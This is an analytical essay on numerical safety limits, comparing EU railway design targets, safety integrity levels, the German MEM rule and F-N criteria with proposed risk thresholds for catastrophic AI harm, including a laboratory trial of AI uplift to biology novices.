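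The best argument for using marginal risk is that it counts only the risk a developer can change. If an attacker can already download a model that gives the same help, a second company may spend a great deal on a filter without making anyone safer. The money might do more good elsewhere. A developer also cannot remove the risk from its competitors' models by withholding its own.

Anthropic goes further, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The cautious developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

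This argument depends on predictions about competitors and on how much good the developer would do by continuing to compete. A company has an interest in judging both favourably. It also takes its competitors' behaviour as given, although they may be making the same argument. If every company continues because the others will, each can be right that its own influence is small, while together they create a risk that none would accept alone.

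Some critics therefore reject marginal risk as an excuse for endangering other people. A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus carelessly cannot defend itself by pointing to another careless laboratory. Williams and colleagues mention that biosecurity experts sometimes consider the added risk low when several laboratories already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation. According to the brief, it is also hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

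Measured by marginal risk, an additional developer can look safer as the world becomes more dangerous. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of causing the same global catastrophe, two developers together create a 19% chance and three a 27.1% chance, so the third adds 8.1 percentage points. If each has an 80% chance instead, two create a 96% chance and three a 99.2% chance. The third then adds only 3.2 points, even though its own model is eight times as likely to cause the catastrophe. A five-point limit on marginal risk would stop the third developer in the first case but let it proceed in the second.

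Marginal risk is therefore useful for choosing between actions, such as funding a filter or a new vaccine, but it is not enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator that used it would also have to limit the total risk, which GAMAB does only if the existing risk was already acceptable. Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, where it promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small.

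### A measured comparison with no AI

One practical advantage of the baseline without AI is that researchers can create it in an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, for the second group.

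The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

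The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with any effect from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

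Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

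The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than their real counterparts. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could work only during the sessions and were not the experts or well-funded teams that might be most dangerous. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. More capable models have appeared since.

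Computer-based tests have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Part of the reason for the difference may be that on-screen questions do not test manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out a procedure. A developer that relied on written tests might therefore overestimate how much its model helps beginners in a laboratory, but it could still underestimate the help to an expert who already has the manual skills.

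Such a trial could support a coarse acceptance rule. If a regulator had allowed models to make beginners up to three times as likely to complete the core tasks, the mid-2025 models would have passed, because the whole confidence interval is below three. The method is impractical for enforcing a limit of a 5% relative increase per release, because researchers would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 6.9% by the usual statistical standards.

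## Numerical safety targets on the railway

Explicit risk estimation needs a criterion, and railways and other dangerous industries use several numerical ones. Some limit how often equipment may fail, some limit one person's yearly risk of death, and others limit how often an accident may kill many people.

### The harmonised design targets

In point 2.5.5 of Annex I to the Regulation, the European Commission sets two limits for failures in the functions of technical systems, such as signalling or door controls. The limit depends on the kind of accident to which a failure could credibly lead directly:

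- **Catastrophic accidents** (many people affected, several killed): at most one failure in a billion operating hours (10<sup>-9</sup> per hour).
- **Critical accidents** (very few people affected, at least one killed): at most one failure in ten million operating hours (10<sup>-7</sup> per hour).

"Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. The proposer chooses between the two limits based on the most credible outcome and can ignore far-fetched outcomes. *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017) suggests that "very few" people normally means no more than five and probably no more than three.

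The guide's examples show how much the limit depends on circumstances. If one door opens while the train is moving, the limit is 10<sup>-7</sup>. If several doors open, it is 10<sup>-9</sup> on a train where passengers usually stand near the doors, but 10<sup>-7</sup> on a long-distance train where they normally sit. For a signal that wrongly shows green, the limit is 10<sup>-9</sup> on a main line, but 10<sup>-7</sup> or looser in a shunting yard, where trains move slowly and usually carry no passengers.

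Suppose a country has 5,000 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year. A function that just meets the stricter limit would fail

5,000 × 4,000 × 10<sup>-9</sup> = 0.02 times a year

across the whole fleet, or once in 50 years. Not every failure would cause an accident. But the limit applies to each function separately, so ten such functions could together fail once in five years.

At 10<sup>-7</sup>, the fleet would have two failures a year per function. For failures of a single door, the guide applies this limit to each door. If every train has 20 doors, the fleet could have about 40 cases a year of a door opening when it should not, 20 times as many as if the limit applied to each train. Most of these cases would probably hurt nobody.

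The design targets supply the premise missing from the safety case for the level crossing at the beginning. Those barriers failed for one train in ten million, or once in 274 years, which is about 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. One of the guide's examples puts level crossings under the looser limit, because 373 level crossing accidents in the EU in 2012 killed 372 people, or about one per accident. The barriers fail about four times as often as that limit allows. The EU Agency for Railways warns in a footnote that the classification may not hold in every country, because the protection at crossings varies. A crossing that full school buses use every day might well belong under the stricter limit.

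### The basis of the two figures

Jovicic explains that the targets correspond to current railway safety levels and resemble those of civil aviation. They therefore mostly reflect what the industry already achieves, rather than a calculation of how many deaths society should accept. The hazard targets for the European Train Control System, a common signalling system, have a similar origin. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* that national railways and authorities had questioned earlier proposals. The working group then asked German and French railway experts to conduct separate studies, which generally followed GAMAB and used accident statistics from existing systems.

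The existing level of safety may be wrong, as with any reference system. This matters less for the design targets because they are only the strictest targets that one country can normally demand before it recognises another country's assessment of electronic equipment. For this, countries need a common figure that they can all accept, even if nobody can prove that it is the right one.

The European Commission also allows exceptions. A member state may require a stricter target through a notified national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer may use a looser target for a particular hazard if it shows that the existing level of safety will not fall.

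Even a proposer that estimates a risk explicitly may do so in words and does not have to use the targets. Britain has kept both targets, but the Office of Rail and Road also expects companies using explicit risk estimation to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which involves a separate test of cost.

### What the targets do not cover

The Regulation rules out using the targets for the railway as a whole. Jovicic considers an overall criterion impossible at present because the railway is too complex and varied. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) gave the targets their present form. It also replaced the term "risk acceptance criteria" for technical systems with "harmonised design targets", which makes it clearer that the targets are requirements for designers.

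The targets also don't apply to purely mechanical parts, such as wheel axles. For a system with both mechanical and electronic parts, the proposer has to separate the hazards and may use the targets only for the electronic ones. Jovicic recommends codes of practice or reference systems for the rest.

The targets do not cover human action either. The legal definition of a technical system includes the design of a driver's controls but not the driver, and the maintenance manual but not the maintenance work. Another large omission is accidents in which all the equipment works. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU*, most of the people who die in railway accidents are on the railway without authorisation, and a railway could meet every design target without preventing any of these deaths.

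Even for electronic equipment, the calculated rate covers only random failures, such as a worn-out relay or a broken circuit. It excludes systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation. If a programmer enters the wrong braking distance, every train has the same fault as soon as the software is installed, and more reliable circuits would not remove it.

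The European Commission therefore adds two conditions in point 2.5.7. The proposer must control systematic faults with safety and quality processes that are as demanding as the target. The proposer must also record the conditions under which the system will work safely as part of the railway, and pass them on to whoever has to ensure that it does. Jovicic considers controlling systematic failures at least as important as controlling random ones. A certificate that a system meets 10<sup>-9</sup> therefore does not guarantee that failures from all causes will occur only once in a billion hours.

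### Credit for barriers outside the system

The Regulation allows a system to fail more often than its target would otherwise permit if a barrier, meaning a measure outside the system, would usually prevent the accident. The barrier may be another technical system or a working procedure. The proposer has to show that the system and barrier together are as safe as the target requires.

On a conventional line, for example, the driver obeys signals beside the track, and automatic train protection brakes the train if the driver misses one. A fault in the protection system causes a collision only if the driver also makes a mistake. The limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> therefore applies to the driver and the equipment together, and the equipment alone is allowed to fail more often. On a driverless train, the protection system has to meet the limit by itself.

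Another of the guide's examples, with invented figures, concerns the lever that sets a train's power. A fault could make the train accelerate when the driver does not want it to, with a collision as the possible result. Two sensors measure the brake pressure, and each detects braking 90% of the time. A controller then cuts the power, but works only half the time. The fault gets past all these barriers in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 of cases, so the lever's permitted failure rate is

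10<sup>-9</sup> ÷ 0.005 = 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour

which is 200 times looser than the original target.

This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If damp always disabled both sensors together, the fault would get through in 5% of cases, and the limit would be ten times stricter. Jovicic therefore requires independence, a documented procedure for any human barrier, and continued monitoring of whether each barrier works as well as the proposer assumed. A company cannot count good luck, or the chance that passengers notice an open door, as a barrier.

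Small errors in these assumptions also matter. If a barrier fails in 2% of cases instead of 1%, the permitted failure rate of the equipment halves. The European Commission requires explicit estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the resulting requirements. A proposer that relies on a very effective barrier may find this hard to show.

### Dividing a target among the parts

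Engineers call the highest acceptable frequency of a hazard its tolerable hazard rate. They divide this rate among the parts of the system whose failures could cause the hazard. If any one of these failures is enough to cause it, the rates for the parts must add up to no more than the total. In its level crossing example, the guide divides a total of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour among five groups of failures, giving each between 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

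Gabler and Hiremath, in *Missing the Mark*, a consultancy paper, divide a rate of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour for a signalling system that fails to detect a train. The system has 60 axle counters, which count the wheels entering and leaving a section of track. It also has eight controllers, a power supply and a communications unit, which makes 70 units in all. With equal shares, each may fail at

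5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> ÷ 70 ≈ 7.1 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour

If the railway added another 60 axle counters, each unit's share of the overall rate would fall to about 3.8 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. A larger system therefore needs more reliable parts to achieve it.

The arithmetic is very different if two parts have to fail together. At the level crossing, one device detects an approaching train and switches on the road signals. If it fails, a separate signal should tell the train driver to stop. A collision becomes possible only if both are faulty at the same time, which happens at a rate of roughly

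λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × (*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the average times before somebody discovers each fault. The times matter because the second part has to fail before anyone has noticed that the first one has.

Frequent checks can allow much less reliable equipment to meet the same safety target. Suppose staff discover a faulty detector after 8 hours and a faulty signal after 24. To keep the combined rate at 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, each device may fail at about 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, or roughly once in six years. If staff discover the faulty signal only during yearly maintenance, its permitted rate falls roughly 300-fold, to about 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour.

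### Safety integrity levels

These rates still cover only random failures. To deal with systematic faults, the European signalling standard EN 50129 links each range of rates to a safety integrity level (SIL):

| Tolerable rate per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | SIL 4 |
| 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | SIL 3 |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | SIL 2 |
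| 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | SIL 1 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) determines how rigorously engineers have to specify, design, test and check the system. SIL 4 is the most demanding. A rate of exactly 10<sup>-7</sup> lies on a boundary, and the guide assigns it to SIL 2 in one place and SIL 3 in another.

Following every SIL 4 procedure does not show that software fails less than once in a hundred million hours. The standards treat the levels only as groups of methods that give "an appropriate level of confidence" when engineers use them effectively. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads the level as a measured failure rate. The confidence also comes from experience with conventional software. Gabler and Hiremath point out that a newer railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI as "Not Recommended" for systems with an integrity level.

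### A limit for each person

The design targets do not limit the risk to any particular passenger. The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) does. It starts from deaths due to natural causes such as illness, which in developed countries are rarest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 in 10,000 per year. As Knochenhauer and colleagues explain, MEM assumes that each person is exposed to 20 technical systems and allows each system to add at most 5% to this rate:

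2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 1/20 = 10<sup>-5</sup> deaths per person per year

A railway may therefore expose a person to an annual risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) gives the same derivation and cites the rail standard EN 50126 for it.

The limit is about 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour when divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. This is about the same number as the stricter design target, but MEM limits one person's risk of death from the whole railway, while the design target limits the failures of one function. A single failure might kill nobody or 200 people. The hourly figure can also mislead, because nobody spends the whole year on a train. A commuter who travels for 500 hours a year could face a risk of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour on board and still be within the yearly limit.

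The signalling department of the Swiss railways, where Bianco and colleagues work, applies MEM to the people who use the railway most. It estimates the total risk from a hazard and divides it among regular commuters and train drivers. The limit is 10<sup>-5</sup> per year for a passenger and 10<sup>-4</sup> for a driver, who has more influence over whether an accident happens. If the risk exceeds the limit, the company has to reduce it whatever the cost. In Bianco and colleagues' experience, the risk to passengers is usually within the limit, and the risk to railway workers exceeds their limit more often.

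Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has looser upper limits on tolerable risk of 10<sup>-3</sup> per year for workers and 10<sup>-4</sup> for the public. Companies must still reduce risks below these limits as far as reasonably practicable. HSE regards a risk of 10<sup>-6</sup> per year as broadly acceptable.

The main objection to MEM is that its numbers are partly arbitrary. Nobody has counted the 20 technical systems, and there is no obvious reason for a railway to get the same allowance as every other system. If all 20 used their full allowance, they would together double a child's risk of death. The limit also falls as medicine improves, even if trains become no more dangerous. If doctors halved the number of children who die of illness, the limit for railways would halve too.

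An advantage of MEM over GAMAB is that its limit does not depend on how safe the existing railway is. MEM also keeps the added risk small compared with the risks everyone already faces, because it starts from the healthiest age group. The exact figure could reasonably be a few times higher or lower.

### When many people could die at once

MEM limits individual risk, the risk to one person. Societal risk concerns accidents that could lead to what HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

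Suppose 10,000 people regularly use a railway line and each has a one-in-a-million risk of dying on it each year. The line might average one accident every 100 years that kills one person, or one accident every 10,000 years that kills 100 people. The individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same in both cases, but in the second case the line could have a disaster.

Engineers show this difference with an F-N curve, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The figures below are invented and cover 50 years.

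| *N* | Accidents that killed *N* or more people | *F* per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

Each row includes the accidents in the rows below it, so the curve cannot rise. An F-N criterion is a line on the same graph, and the risk is unacceptable wherever the curve lies above the line.

Knochenhauer and colleagues give an example that Norwegian offshore operators have used for the risk to outsiders:

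*F*(*N*) = 1 / (100*N*)

Accidents that kill at least one person may happen at most once in 100 years, those that kill at least ten once in 1,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 once in 10,000 years. The operators also aim for frequencies a hundred times lower where this is reasonably practicable.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives a criterion for a single point on such a graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. The Norwegian line passes through this point, since 100 × 50 = 5,000. HSE consulted the public on its tolerability criteria and reports that respondents identified no area where the criteria would cause difficulties. This gives them some legitimacy, though it does not show that 5,000 is a better figure than 2,000 or 10,000.

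The Norwegian line reduces the permitted frequency of accidents only in proportion to the number of deaths. Both versions of the railway line with 10,000 passengers would just meet it. To limit disasters more severely, a regulator could use a steeper line, such as *F*(*N*) = 1 / (100*N*<sup>2</sup>). The accident that kills 100 people could then happen only once in a million years, while the limit for a single death would stay the same.

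The Swiss railways take a similar view when they compare the costs and benefits of safety measures. Bianco and colleagues multiply the expected loss by an aversion factor of 0.8 times the square root of the number of deaths. One accident that kills 100 people counts as 100 × 0.8 × 10 = 800, while 100 accidents that each kill one person count as 80 in total. The railways would therefore pay ten times as much to prevent the single large accident.

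They rightly call this factor controversial. A railway that spends more on preventing disasters has less to spend on preventing single deaths, so more people may die overall. They justify the factor on the grounds that the public reacts disproportionately to large accidents. A better justification might be that a disaster can do further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals, but this would not necessarily lead to a square root.

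The effect of an F-N criterion also depends on whether it applies to a single site, a railway line or a whole network. If 100 industrial sites each just met HSE's criterion, the country could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every 50 years. A railway company could likewise make its F-N curve look better by drawing one for each line instead of one for the whole network. British rail guidance avoids this problem by rejecting the term "societal risk" for railways, so HSE's 50-death criterion matters mainly for other industries.

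The most important part of the curve is usually based on the least data. In the table, the figure for 50 deaths comes from a single accident. If that accident had happened a year after the period ended, the recorded frequency would have been zero. Engineers therefore have to estimate the frequency of large accidents with models, which adds uncertainty.

### Objections to fixed limits

Many experts have doubted whether anyone should use such numbers. HSE acknowledged in its work on nuclear power that some considered risk estimates too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand. Others thought the public did not want to know. HSE replied that many people were worried about industrial risks and should have an accurate account of them. This answers the second group better than the first, because an account based on very uncertain estimates may not be accurate.

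Knochenhauer and colleagues found the same concern about uncertainty in the nuclear and offshore industries. Nuclear risk estimates can also change a lot over time, and mostly increase, as analysts include more kinds of accident and more detail. A power station could therefore meet a limit one year and exceed it the next, even though the station itself had not changed. This gives a company a reason to avoid analysing its risks thoroughly, unless the regulator checks how complete the analysis is.

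Offshore engineers also worry that companies concentrate on meeting the limit and stop looking for the safest affordable design. Defenders of numerical limits reply that a stated limit lets others see how the company reached its decision. Experience in the nuclear industry partly supports them, since comparing estimates with limits has revealed weaknesses in design and procedures that operators then corrected.

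Nuclear regulators mostly deal with the uncertainty by treating the limits for existing plants as guides. Limits for new plants tend to be stricter. If an estimate for an existing plant exceeds the limit, the operator looks for the cause and a way to correct it, and the regulator does not automatically act. This flexibility seems sensible for a power station that is already running and would be expensive to replace, but a limit that a company can exceed without consequences does not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

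## Setting a numerical limit for catastrophic AI risk

Railway limits cover accidents that kill from one person to a few hundred. A limit for catastrophic AI risk would have to start at about a thousand deaths and extend to the whole human population. AI developers rarely state such a limit. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, and it is often unclear how much risk these allow.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

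A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. A regulator might require that a model have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing 1,000 or more deaths. A capability threshold is instead defined by something a model can do, such as guide a biology graduate through producing a known pathogen.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. The amount of computing used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

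Their method has three steps. A regulator or company chooses a risk threshold, then builds a risk model that traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. A very simple risk model for biological attacks, with invented figures, could be

added risk per year = *a* × (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) × *k*

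where *a* is the number of groups per year that attempt an attack with the model's help, *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are a group's chances of success without and with the model, and *k* is the chance that a successful attack kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose one group tries every five years (*a* = 0.2), *s*<sub>0</sub> is 1% and *k* is 5%. If the regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, then

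*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub> ≤ 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.01

The model is therefore allowed to raise a group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The developer has to find out which capabilities would have this effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a suitable kind of test, similar to Hong and colleagues' trial with novices. If such trials suggested that a model scoring 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would double the chance of success, the developer could set its capability threshold at 60% minus a safety margin. A model scoring above the threshold would need safeguards. If a filter stopped nine in ten groups from getting any help, the model could add ten percentage points to the chance of success of the group that got through and remain within the limit.

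The developer can then decide about each new model from its test score, but this decision is only as reliable as the risk model used to set the threshold. If two groups a year made an attempt, instead of one every five years, the permitted increase would fall to a tenth of a percentage point and a threshold of 60% would be far too high. An error in the estimated number of attempts may also be harder to notice once the estimate has been converted into a test score.

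Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A developer whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or test more thoroughly. The precedent is American nuclear regulation, in which regulators use numerical safety goals to help decide what to require of power stations in general.

### Progress by 2026

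Almost two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is. Developers also use the thresholds differently. Some bar the release of a model that crosses one, while others require a particular set of safeguards, such as tighter security.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two ways of connecting an AI model's abilities to harm. The first is a more detailed version of the formula above. Analysts divide an attack into steps and use test scores to help estimate how much the AI model changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They then calculate a range for the yearly damage. Researchers have built nine such risk models for cyberattacks.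 The second is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. It can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can use it to calculate the chance that a threat exceeds a chosen risk threshold.

Both methods depend heavily on expert judgement. Most current risk models also treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A risk model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related. In the example above, a more capable AI model might both attract more groups and give each a better chance of success, so an analyst who raised only the chance of success would underestimate the risk.

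### Arguments for and against a number

A numerical limit lets developers compare different risks. A developer that sets capability thresholds separately for each type of risk might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster from cyberattacks but only a one-in-a-million chance of an equally severe disaster from biological weapons, without noticing the inconsistency. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this. But a company that has also written down its limit cannot so easily decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A numerical limit also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards, whereas a code of practice might tie them to methods that soon become outdated.

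The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts may not think of the scenario that matters. Developers know what their models can do, but governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither could fill in even the simple formula above alone.

Unreliable estimates also weaken the argument about commitment, because a company that cannot change its limit can still change its estimate. If it assumed one attempt every 50 years instead of every five, a model that helped attackers ten times as much would pass, and the assumption would be hard to disprove. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes the result harder to manipulate, but it would not correct a mistake that all the assessors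 share.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many consequences for its supplier to foresee. A regulator could answer this by applying the threshold only to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company stands between the developer and the person who misuses the model.

Some people may object to any numerical limit because they consider certain risks intolerable. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the international bans on chemical and biological weapons. A ban works well if everyone can recognise what it forbids. But a developer usually does not know whether its model could cause a catastrophe, so even under a ban it would have to decide how sure to be that the model could not cause one before releasing it. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about how hard it is to agree on an acceptable risk, noting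 that developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they say how much.

### Numbers proposed so far

Few published limits for AI risk specify both a probability and an amount of harm. The clearest is the illustrative limit in Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch, which is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This limit also covers extinction but doesn't set a lower probability for it.

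Other documents give only part of a limit. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to assess "catastrophic risk", which Jackson and colleagues summarise as risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition has no maximum probability, unlike HSE's criterion for industrial sites, which also starts at 50 deaths. The EU Code of Practice gives an example of a numerical risk estimate, but with the letters X and Y in place of the figures. Koessler and colleagues explain how to choose a limit and consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so.

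They find that regulators have generally set limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, and it has produced wide agreement on individual risk, for which many regulators use one in a million per year, but very little on large accidents. The table compares some limits for events that kill 1,000 people.

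| Limit | Yearly probability or frequency |
|---|---|
| British limits for transporting dangerous substances | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Norwegian offshore line, at 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 |
| Buhl and colleagues' illustration, for one AI model | 1 in 10 million |
| Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

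The British accept a risk a thousand times larger than one the Swiss consider unacceptable. A regulator who adopted another industry's limit for AI could therefore end up with almost any number, depending on the industry.

Weighing costs against benefits is more principled but difficult. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out many of its benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

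### From a railway limit to a limit for extinction

The rail rules do not give a single number either. MEM, the German rule based on natural death rates, limits the risk to each person from one technical system to 1 in 100,000 per year. If everyone dies in an extinction, each person's risk of dying that way equals the probability of extinction. MEM therefore allows a yearly extinction probability of 1 in 100,000. With a world population of 8 billion, this amounts to

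8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 80,000 expected deaths per year

An F-N line, which limits how often an event may kill *N* or more people, gives a very different answer. The line through HSE's limit for industrial sites, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, is

*F*(*N*) = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *b* determines how steeply the permitted frequency falls. With *b* = 1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With *b* = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. The table also includes *b* = 1.5, which corresponds to the extra weight that the Swiss railways give to large accidents when they compare costs and benefits.

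| Rule | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| MEM | 10<sup>-5</sup> (1 in 100,000) | 80,000 |
| F-N line, *b* = 1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> (about 1 in a trillion) | 0.01 |
| F-N line, *b* = 1.5 | 10<sup>-16</sup> | Less than one in a million |
| F-N line, *b* = 2 | 8 × 10<sup>-21</sup> (less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>) | Less than one in ten billion |

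The loosest limit is more than a quadrillion times the strictest. The differences come from value judgements, so a regulator could not choose a limit by collecting more data about AI.

MEM limits each individual's risk of death but doesn't account for how many people die together. A technology that kills 80,000 people worldwide every year, with everyone equally at risk, just meets the limit, and so does one with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing everyone. MEM also allows for 20 technical systems. If each of them could cause extinction and just met the limit, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 2%.

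An F-N line with *b* = 1 gives every death the same weight, whether people die separately or together. It is much stricter than MEM mainly because HSE chose its limit for a single industrial site, and the calculation treats AI, which people use all over the world, as one such site. If a regulator decided that AI was as useful as a million industrial sites and deserved a million times the allowance, the limit would rise to about one in 800,000 per year. The calculation also extends the line to an event 160 million times as large as the one HSE considered, and nobody has shown that a preference about 50 deaths holds at that scale.

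With *b* = 2, each death counts for more when more people die at once. A death in an extinction would count 160 million times as much as a death in an accident that kills 50. The further harm a disaster does to its survivors may justify some extra weight, but not in the case of extinction, because there would be no survivors.

### Whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If 8 billion people died in separate accidents over several centuries, others would continue to have children, write books and run countries, but all of that would end if the same number died at once. Anyone who counts this as a further loss needs a stricter limit than one based on the number of deaths alone.

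Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 10<sup>14</sup> lives. If each counted as much as a death today, the F-N line with *b* = 1 would give a limit of about 10<sup>-16</sup> per year instead of 10<sup>-12</sup>.

Regulators have good reasons to hesitate before using such a figure. A person who never exists is not deprived of anything as someone who dies is, and many people would give potential lives little or no weight. Nobody knows how long humanity would otherwise last. If a regulator treated the loss as infinite, any probability of extinction above zero would be too high, whether from AI or any other conceivable cause.

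The benefits of AI could be a reason to loosen the limit. If AI prevented a million deaths a year through better medicine, someone who compared only expected deaths could accept a yearly extinction probability of 1 in 8,000, which is also a million expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. That is over 12 times looser than MEM. Most people would probably reject this trade, perhaps because of the lost future or because they never agreed to take the risk, but a comparison of expected deaths leaves out both reasons.

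A regulator does not always have to settle these questions. A developer whose own best estimate of yearly extinction risk was 1 in 1,000 would exceed every limit in the table, and even the limit of 1 in 8,000. The choice between the rules matters for estimates below that level, where evidence that a model meets the limit is also harder to find.

### Per model, per company or for the whole industry

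A limit also has to specify the unit it applies to. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that nuclear operators in the United States have to show that a reactor's core will suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. This limit is the same for each reactor however many the country builds, so a country with 100 reactors that just met it could expect one such accident every century, and a country with 1,000 could expect one every decade.

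The combined risk would also grow under Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year, because it applies to each model separately. If five companies each released three models a year, there would be 45 models after three years, with a combined risk of up to one in about 220,000 per year. Models that people have downloaded would count toward the total indefinitely.

A limit per operating hour, like those in the rail design targets, would be even less suitable. If a developer ran a million copies of a model at once, a limit of one failure per billion hours for each copy would allow almost nine failures a year.

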